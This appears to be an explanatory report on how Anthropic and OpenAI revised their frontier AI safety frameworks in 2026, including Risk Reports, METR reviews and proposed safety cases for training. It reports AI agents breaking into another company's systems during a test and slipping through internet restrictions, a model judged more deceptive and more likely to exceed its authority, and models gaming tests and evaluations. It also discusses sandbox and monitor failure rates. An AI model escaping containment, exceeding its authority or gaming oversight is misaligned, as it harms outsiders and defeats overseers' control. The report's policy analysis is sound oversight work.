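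The automated R&D threshold went through three definitions in less than five months. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, specified twice the progress. It also counted the threshold as reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

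Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the pace to be double both that rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly.

For example, suppose effective compute used to grow at most ninefold a year. New ideas have since become harder to find, so growth would now be only threefold a year without AI tools, but with them it is still ninefold. At the threefold rate, ninefold growth would take two years, so AI has doubled the pace. This could cross the threshold under version 3.1 but does not under version 3.4, because Anthropic would need 81-fold (9 × 9) growth in a year to double its previous fastest pace.

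Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress may well stay steady. That is a fair reason, but a company in this position would already get half its progress from AI without having reached the threshold.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, also lets Anthropic describe its models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic no longer has to share the full text with all staff who have regular clearance, because some information had become too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company. In return, it has to disclose every redaction in the public version, which it said its previous report had already done. The report now has to cover internal models only if they pose greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D, so a model whose only new danger is an ability to design weapons can be left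 out until its release.

### The reports so far

In its first Risk Report, published in February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models automating R&D as very low. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR did not change this conclusion in an updated review that considered Anthropic's planned changes.

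In April, Anthropic published a separate risk report on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company had found errors that it did not think posed a significant safety risk for this model, but it admitted that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It said it would have to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low.

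Anthropic published its second full Risk Report on 14 August, 30 days after the report's coverage date of 15 July. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and it revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ratings had worsened since February. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from non-novel weapons higher, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. Those classifiers were the main protection in the Safeguards Report for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low", but with less confidence, because models had begun to score near the maximum on its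 best tests.

Anthropic based its conclusion about misalignment on a "core argument" of eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe misalignment present in most situations is "very unlikely". Claim 6 is that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chance of such misalignment were 2% and the chance of preventing the harm were 60%, the remaining risk would be 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. Because Claim 6 is so modest, most of the reassurance has to come from Claim 3.

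Anthropic supports claim 3 with four arguments, based on earlier models, deliberately flawed training, the actual training of these models, and the alignment assessment. Each alone shows only that misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", provided they do not all fail for the same reason. They might, because if a model recognises and games the alignment assessment, its predecessors may have done so too, which would make the good experience with them weaker evidence. Anthropic lists awareness of tests as a limitation of its analysis. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, though Anthropic itself recommends that developers treat this kind of evidence with caution as models improve.

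### METR's review of the August report

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that the trust had not used its new power to request an outside review when the August report came out, and thought it should do so next time. Anthropic had also concluded that its models were below the automated R&D threshold, so the policy did not require it to commission a review. Anthropic still let METR examine the R&D section as part of a much larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

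In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold", apparently the automated R&D threshold.

METR investigated for 11 weeks, with access to internal test scores, training details and staff interviews. It estimated that as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on the findings. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely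 on its judgement more than would be ideal.

In one piece of public evidence, a combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports METR's finding that more computing power was not the cause. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are unreliable, but if they were accurate, the gap between 12 and 2 would mean that little of a researcher's extra output turns into faster progress.

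Whether these figures cross the threshold depends partly on whether 1.9 counts as double. The other conditions look easier to meet, since METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. Her view drew on the October findings, so it does not prove that Anthropic was wrong about its July models.

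The review also shows how quickly a Risk Report becomes outdated. By the time METR published its assessment of Anthropic's models as of 15 July, Anthropic had finished training two more, Model 3 and Model 4.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic gave two main reasons for abandoning its old commitments. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. As thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy had not produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. Anthropic's trouble ruling out the weapons threshold for Claude Opus 4 and the AI R&D-4 threshold for Opus 4.6 supports this.

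But the rewrite did not make the thresholds clearer, as the three definitions of automated R&D show. Anthropic had also dealt with ambiguity by applying the protections or writing the report whenever it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. That approach becomes more demanding as models improve, but it kept the burden of proof on the company.

The second reason was that one company cannot achieve some protections alone. This is partly a technical claim, that a private company may be unable to keep out a determined state whatever it spends. The recommendation of security near RAND's fourth level fits that worry. It is also a strategic claim, because Anthropic could delay a model by itself but believes that this might make the world less safe if others carried on. Most of Anthropic's explanation in version 3.0 concerns the strategic claim, which is a prediction about competitors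 and much harder to check. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* adds that Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who is now at Anthropic and advocated for the change, said that making such specific commitments had been a mistake. Thezvi replied that people had relied on them. He was glad that Anthropic announced the change before it broke the old rules, but thought the company had broken important promises and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

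Critics such as Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, object that Anthropic has given up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about the risk, and has kept mostly a duty to report. The text largely supports this criticism. Anthropic must publish its assessment, its view of the benefits and any changes to its protections, but it has no general duty to stop if the assessment is bad. The chief executive and the RSO still approve deployment and development plans, but they no longer have a fixed standard for refusing them.

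The exceptions are that Anthropic must keep protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as ASL-3, and must delay highly capable models in two situations described in the appendix on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. For as long as it keeps a significant lead, it must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, and it must match their overall reduction of risk. Neither duty applies if even one rival is close behind and careless.

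The old commitment was not absolute either, since Anthropic could relax its rules, but only if it had evidence of a careless rival. The default has changed, and the rules now require Anthropic to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals.

Anthropic added a passage on pausing in version 3.1. It explained that it could pause development whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require it, and said that this had already been true under version 3.0. Under version 3.4, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the appendix does not cover. This addresses the concern that the new policy discouraged pauses, but not the critics' objection, because every company is free to pause and Anthropic could keep its promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

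METR's findings illustrate the change from version 2.2. If Anthropic accepted that it had crossed the automated R&D threshold, it would have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report and carry out its plans for security research, logging and red-teaming. It would have to delay only if one of the two situations in the appendix applied. Under version 2.2, crossing a threshold for roughly the same acceleration required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security or restrict deployment and further training.

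In a public reply to Calvin, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety. For example, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. He thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back without being obliged to. But none of the four thresholds in the policy concerns cyberattacks, so nobody could have predicted the delay by reading the policy, or objected under its terms if Anthropic had released the models in February.

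## OpenAI in 2026: from safeguards reports to safety cases for training

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has had a threshold for cyberattacks since 2023. On 1 September 2026, it announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level, Critical. By then the company knew that a model could do serious damage before its release, because in July agents it was testing (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into another company's systems. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote its two reports mainly to decide about releases. At the end of September, it proposed to write a safety case before continuing to train a model.

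### A second framework for legal duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new framework has a lower bar for harm than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which set it at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model now meets the bar if it could materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and the top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Persuasion, which OpenAI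 had dropped from that framework, returns as part of a fourth category, "harmful manipulation". This category has no tiers yet, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

For each covered model, OpenAI documents its findings in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details in system cards or elsewhere at launch. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it updates the report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk have been materially undermined, for example by further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether an update is necessary. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception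 could apply often, since OpenAI was already testing a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after the launch.

OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This is closer to a safety case than the Safeguards Report in version 2, which required an assessment of the residual risk but not the reasoning behind it. However, OpenAI does not prescribe a structure for the justification or promise to publish it. The framework applies mainly to released models, and it covers internally used models only in some cases where the risk is that they get around human oversight.

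OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU, where its board oversees the risks. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for information about deployment decisions.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), senior executives and several department heads can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The company calls this an "update and approval process" but does not say who must approve the changes.

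### The breach in July and the pause in August

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a software company, were taking a cybersecurity test. They ran on an unreleased model other than Astra, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the incident, which implies that they were not in force during the test. A Safeguards Report would not have fixed this, because it assesses the protections for a planned deployment.

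OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code and reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

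On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework so that its new safeguards would cover both training and deployment. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements.

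OpenAI had previously monitored mainly internal deployments and frontier RL runs, not every test and training run in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools if a model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and for Astra whenever it used tools. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour before being paused. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models.

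Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The sources were anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages, and OpenAI's own description of the gaps in its monitoring makes the account more credible.

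### The rule for Critical models and what OpenAI did

Astra was the first model to which OpenAI had to apply version 2's rules for Critical models.

| Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| Expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model | Promised an update on 18 August, and applied the existing definition of Critical on 1 September |
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused some training for two weeks, kept a large run on hold until 28 August and continued smaller work under stricter controls |
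| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Isolated its research systems better, extended monitoring and raised its standards for alignment |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Judged on 1 September that the safeguards were good enough, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI did not update the framework first. On 28 September it was still working on a framework that would codify its new practices. In Version 2 it had said it expected to make the update, which is weaker than promising to. But without the update, OpenAI had to decide what would be adequate for a Critical model while it was developing one.

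Whether OpenAI obeyed the halt rule depends on when the rule began to apply. On a literal reading, it applied only once OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached Critical. By then OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient, so the rule did not require a halt. On a more cautious reading, the rule applied from 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's practice supports the cautious reading, since the Frontier Governance Framework gives examples of models that OpenAI treated as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

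In the 25 days between the two announcements, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on Astra. A significant number of projects remained paused, but some Astra training and tests continued because they met the new requirements. The large RL run for future versions of Astra restarted four days before OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

OpenAI could argue that all this was consistent with the rule, because the work that continued had specified safeguards, but it did not make that argument publicly. It explained the pause as a choice to take the time its standards required. Neither the August post nor *Path to Astra* mentioned the halt rule or said whether SAG, the chief executive or the board had approved the restart. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether version 2 required the pause.

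### Why OpenAI considered Astra safe enough to release

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical because, in tests, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company had to guard against harm from people who misuse the model and from the model itself.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers and monitored risky accounts more closely. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, an attacker could still get past the refusals by trying repeatedly. If each of ten different jailbreaks independently had an 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The classifiers and account monitoring would then have to stop the attacker. OpenAI also limited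 advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

For the second source of harm, OpenAI built a test based on the July breach. It gave models very difficult or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the systems in 56% of the tests when it had no production safeguards, and Astra never did.

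How much that zero shows depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI did not give in *Path to Astra*. With 100 tests, a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no attempts. Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, a possibility that OpenAI now tells its researchers to track. The company added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and stop suspicious actions, but wrote that these monitors could not replace good alignment.

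Two events later in September showed how quickly such evidence can become outdated. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had emphasised staying within its authority as one of Astra's improvements. Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that would not have been good for users.

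### What a safety case for training should cover

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, "should be required" before it continues any frontier RL run. The requirement would depend on the kind of training, not on whether the model had reached High or Critical. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

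The safety case has to deal with three subjects, which are alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Alignment training should keep the model from learning bad habits. For example, if a programming exercise rewards the model whenever all tests pass, and the model finds that deleting the tests earns the reward, training teaches it to delete tests. OpenAI wants AI agents and people to find and repair such exercises beforehand, and wants the graders that score the model's work to penalise cheating. Researchers should also test the model's behaviour, including in worst-case situations, and measure how often it recognises that it is being tested. The company proposes blocking a training run if this rate crosses set thresholds.

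Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning. If a grader penalized suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing it down without changing its behavior. Monitors would then lose one of their best sources of information.

For containment, OpenAI wants several layers of security around the sandboxes (the closed-off environments in which models train) and the computers that host them. Red teams should keep attacking these defences, using versions of the model saved during training if a safety analysis shows this is acceptable. OpenAI should store tamper-proof records of what its agents do, so that investigators can rely on them.

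Monitoring is meant to catch as much known misbehaviour as possible. A training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In August, OpenAI had relied on staff to pause the activity.

Thezvi called the full list a good target and thought OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it did everything on it. But he did not think that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, because a list of known risks can always leave out a risk. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons.

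### Making the case before training continues

Feakins and colleagues define safety cases in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended them to development, including training and fine-tuning. A safety case for training is harder to make because the model it covers does not exist yet. Researchers can test earlier versions and look at previous runs, but they then have to argue that the next version will not be too different.

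An invented example shows how such an argument can fail. Agents in a 60-day run seriously attempt to escape once every ten days. The sandbox stops nine out of ten attempts, and monitors catch nine out of ten escapes in time. OpenAI can therefore expect 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06 uncaught escapes over the run. But after 30 days, the model has become better at escaping and writes down less of its reasoning. The sandbox and the monitors now each stop only half. The expected number for the second half is then 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which raises the total for the run to 0.78.

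The level crossing's safety case failed because the railway decided to raise the speed limit. In training, the model changes without any such decision, because the purpose of training is to make it more capable. A safety case written before the run therefore has to specify when to test the model again and what result would stop the run, which is why the word "continuing" in OpenAI's proposal matters. Under the proposal, the company should also be ready to pause every affected run if it discovers a problem, such as a new security flaw, that could invalidate the safety case.

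Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, summarised OpenAI's attitude as that training must go ahead and the company would try to minimise incidents. He thought OpenAI should proceed only if it could guarantee that it would not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. By that standard, even 0.06 escapes would be too many. Thezvi would accept some risk if OpenAI could and did pay for any damage, but not if the damage could be catastrophic.

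This problem hardly arises in a Safeguards Report. Delaying a release does not make the public less protected, whereas a training run can harm people outside the company who have never heard of it. The main safeguards also differ, because identity checks and filters on customers' questions do not contain an agent that no customer is using.

| | Safeguards Report | Justification under the Frontier Governance Framework | Safety case for training |
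|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026, as a guideline |
| Needed before | Release of a High model | Deployment of a covered model | Starting or continuing a frontier RL run |
| Main question | Do the safeguards reduce the risk of this deployment enough? | Why is the remaining risk acceptable, and what could change that? | Can training go on without the model causing harm? |
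| Who decides | Chief executive, advised by SAG | Chief executive, advised by SAG | Senior leaders, each with a veto |

### Dissent and vetoes

OpenAI also proposed a new review procedure. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and reports on both in a "dissent report". The people who run the training must respond to it. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Under the proposal, each of them can veto the run.

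Under version 2, SAG could only make recommendations. Individual vetoes are a considerable change because one sceptic can stop the run, but everyone on the list is a senior manager. Thezvi wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the power to stop a run would not be held by a single level of management.

Managers also have an interest in finishing a run on time. OpenAI's answer is to hold the senior leader in charge directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and to consider safety in performance reviews. The Safety and Security Committee should have access to the safety cases, and auditors should see enough to check whether the arguments are valid. After a serious incident, OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the results of its investigation.

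A dissent report is useful only if employees feel free to write one, and a dispute in October cast doubt on whether they do. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the July breach. They allege in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and they warn of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

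OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about why the researchers were dismissed. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees may not know which conversations with outside researchers the company would treat as sharing secrets.

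### A commitment or a proposal

In September, OpenAI cautiously called its list "initial guidelines" and described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It invited feedback and said that a framework would follow, but it was reportedly already applying the guidelines internally. They were therefore more than a suggestion to the industry but less than a rule in the Preparedness Framework. Because OpenAI expected to revise the guidelines within weeks, departing from one would not clearly break a promise.

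The company also admitted that it would be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power plants. It attributed this to the unpredictable complexity that appears at each new level of ability. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned, criticised the company's culture in an essay published on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI fixed problems only after they emerged and released models too quickly to take enough care. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wanted AI companies to learn from experts in nuclear engineering and aviation.

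OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Both explanations may be true. But if Robinson is right, a new document will achieve little unless OpenAI also gives the people writing it time to act on what they find.

### From October to December

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, has a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI had previously described safety cases only as an aspiration, but by 18 November it had written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had "introduced" them and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

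OpenAI also described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. These reviews address part of what the September guidelines left out. During research, the company trains frontier models without live internet access and relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident of their alignment. As a model gains access to more people and systems, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the product.

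The November post was vaguer and weaker on approval than the September proposal, which let each senior reviewer veto a run. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which leaves open whether either group had to agree before training resumed. The September promise of publication covered investigations of incidents, not the safety cases, which were for internal oversight bodies and auditors.

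Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint body for safety standards and hoped to set it up by early 2027, according to thezvi.

Around 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing common standards. Every company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set level of ability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI cited its own pause as a costly decision made without knowing whether its rivals applied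 comparable standards. It did not specify who would enforce the common standards.

The levels would depend largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning a cyberattack without reaching the next perplexity level, and only the other tests would show that a new demonstration of its safeguards was due.

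## How the required documents compare with safety cases in other industries

The three frameworks require documents that fall short of the safety cases written for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Anthropic's Safeguards Report, under version 2.2 of its framework, came closest. Google DeepMind calls its document a safety case but specifies little of what it must contain. Anthropic's Risk Report is the only one of the documents whose overall reasoning outsiders must sometimes review.

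### Six features of a safety case

A safety case needs a top-level claim with a stated scope, because no system is safe in every use. The British Ministry of Defence's standard for military systems, which Feakins and colleagues quote, calls for a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". An aircraft that is safe for patrols over the North Sea needs a new safety argument before it refuels in the air over a war zone.

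The argument from the evidence to this claim has to be explicit, because someone who takes over the system five years later will not know why a trial matters unless the engineers who ran it wrote that down. Evidence from 2014 suggests that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, which lets a newcomer trace each claim to its support.

Each step also needs its own evidence, and more of it where a failure would do more harm. Carmakers assess how dangerous a part's failure would be and use the result to set the safety integrity level the part must reach, so brakes need stronger evidence than a reading light. Feakins and colleagues see a rough parallel in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). But each AI company writes its own levels, whereas carmakers can follow an international standard.

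Authors must also address evidence against their claim. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people behind its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He called such confirmatory exercises "paper safety". One remedy is a hazard log, a running list of known dangers and what is being done about each. Clymer and colleagues propose a stronger remedy for AI, in which reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason for caution, but they do not show that the two would work badly together.

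Someone independent of the author should review a safety case, since authors have usually worked on the system and want to see it in use. British regulations of 1992 required the operator of an offshore oil or gas installation to write a safety case and get it accepted by the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

Finally, the owner must keep the safety case up to date. The armed forces reassess their equipment until they scrap it, and safety engineers call a safety case that nobody opens after approval "shelf-ware". AI researchers have sometimes missed this point. Bowen and colleagues wrote that a British defence standard of 1997 let a developer stop testing once it had confirmed one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading of the standard, and suspect that the safety cases AI researchers write may have encouraged it.

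### What the four texts require

| Feature | Anthropic's Safeguards Report (version 2.2) | Anthropic's Risk Report (version 3.4) | OpenAI's Safeguards Report (version 2) | Google DeepMind's safety case (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with a scope | Yes: protections meet the ASL-3 standard | Partly: fixed scope, open conclusion | Partly: residual risk of a planned deployment | Yes: severe risks from the model's CCLs are acceptable |
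| Explicit argument | Yes | Yes | Partly: dangers matched to safeguards | Yes |
| Evidence for each step | Yes, for each criterion | Partly: for each model and threat | Partly: for each safeguard | Not specified |
| Counter-evidence | Partly: signs to monitor, set in advance | Yes | Partly: limits of the information | Partly: in the accompanying risk assessment |
| Independent review | Partly: security only | In some circumstances | Internal group only | Reviewer not identified |
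| Upkeep | Yes: at least once a year | Yes: every three to six months | When a deployment changes | Optional |

The security half of the Safeguards Report had an unusually exact scope. Anthropic listed the attackers it had to stop, such as criminal hackers and terrorist organisations, and the attackers that were out of scope, including roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. It also expected independent experts to validate its security threat modelling and test its defences, but it did not expect this for the deployment half.

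The weakness of the Safeguards Report was that Anthropic had to show only that it met the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic wrote that the standard was "intended" to reduce risk to acceptable levels, but it did not have to argue that the standard did so. The railway engineers would leave the same gap if they proved that the barrier met a ten-second rule without showing that ten seconds was fast enough.

Anthropic has to assess the remaining risk directly in a Risk Report, which closes that gap. It also promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk" and to share what it finds, and it asks staff to look for weaknesses in the draft. No other document in the table has as strong a rule on counter-evidence. However, a Risk Report is still complete if it finds a high risk, whereas a safety case would have failed.

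OpenAI's Safeguards Report requires evidence but not the reasoning that connects it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead requires an argument that somebody can assess, but every kind of evidence it lists is optional. A short, well-reasoned document with no red-team results could therefore meet its definition. Google DeepMind also promises to test the "effectiveness and limitations" of its protections, but in the residual risk assessment, so a reader needs both documents.

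Other developers require even less of an argument. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements that recur in the policies of twelve companies, and a written argument that a model is safe is not among them. All twelve policies cover protections for deployed models, accountability and policy updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and only seven cover drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. METR also notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Their approach is closer to the fixed tests in Anthropic's first policy than to a safety case. METR's comparison dates from December 2025, before the first Risk Report.

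### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers mostly argue from tests of a finished model and leave out the decisions that made it safe or dangerous. This extends their point about test flights.

Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard and reduce it only if they cannot. For example, a model can help with weapons because its training data includes relevant science, and the data is too vast for developers to remove all of it. They can next train the model on human ratings so that it refuses dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so they add a method that teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The safety case records each step, why it was not enough and what risk remains.

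The record matters because fixing one hazard can create another. Training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. Someone then has to decide whether to accept that side effect or work to reduce it. Testing the model on questions about weapons would not reveal that anyone had made this choice.

None of the four documents has to explain why the company chose its training data or model design. The Risk Report comes closest, because Anthropic must describe what it did to align each model. OpenAI's proposed safety case for training would go further, although it would still start with a training run rather than the decision to build that kind of model.

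Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards too narrow. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If developers accidentally train a model towards a slightly wrong goal, it is unclear whether this counts as a hazard from the start or only once the model could kill thousands. An engineer would want to record it early, while it is easy to fix. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels move in this direction, though they don't require a safety case.

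Another omission is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Readers also need to know why the tests would have found the ability to carry out such an attack if the model had it. Anthropic's old Capability Report required much of that explanation, but its successor has no equivalent list of criteria.

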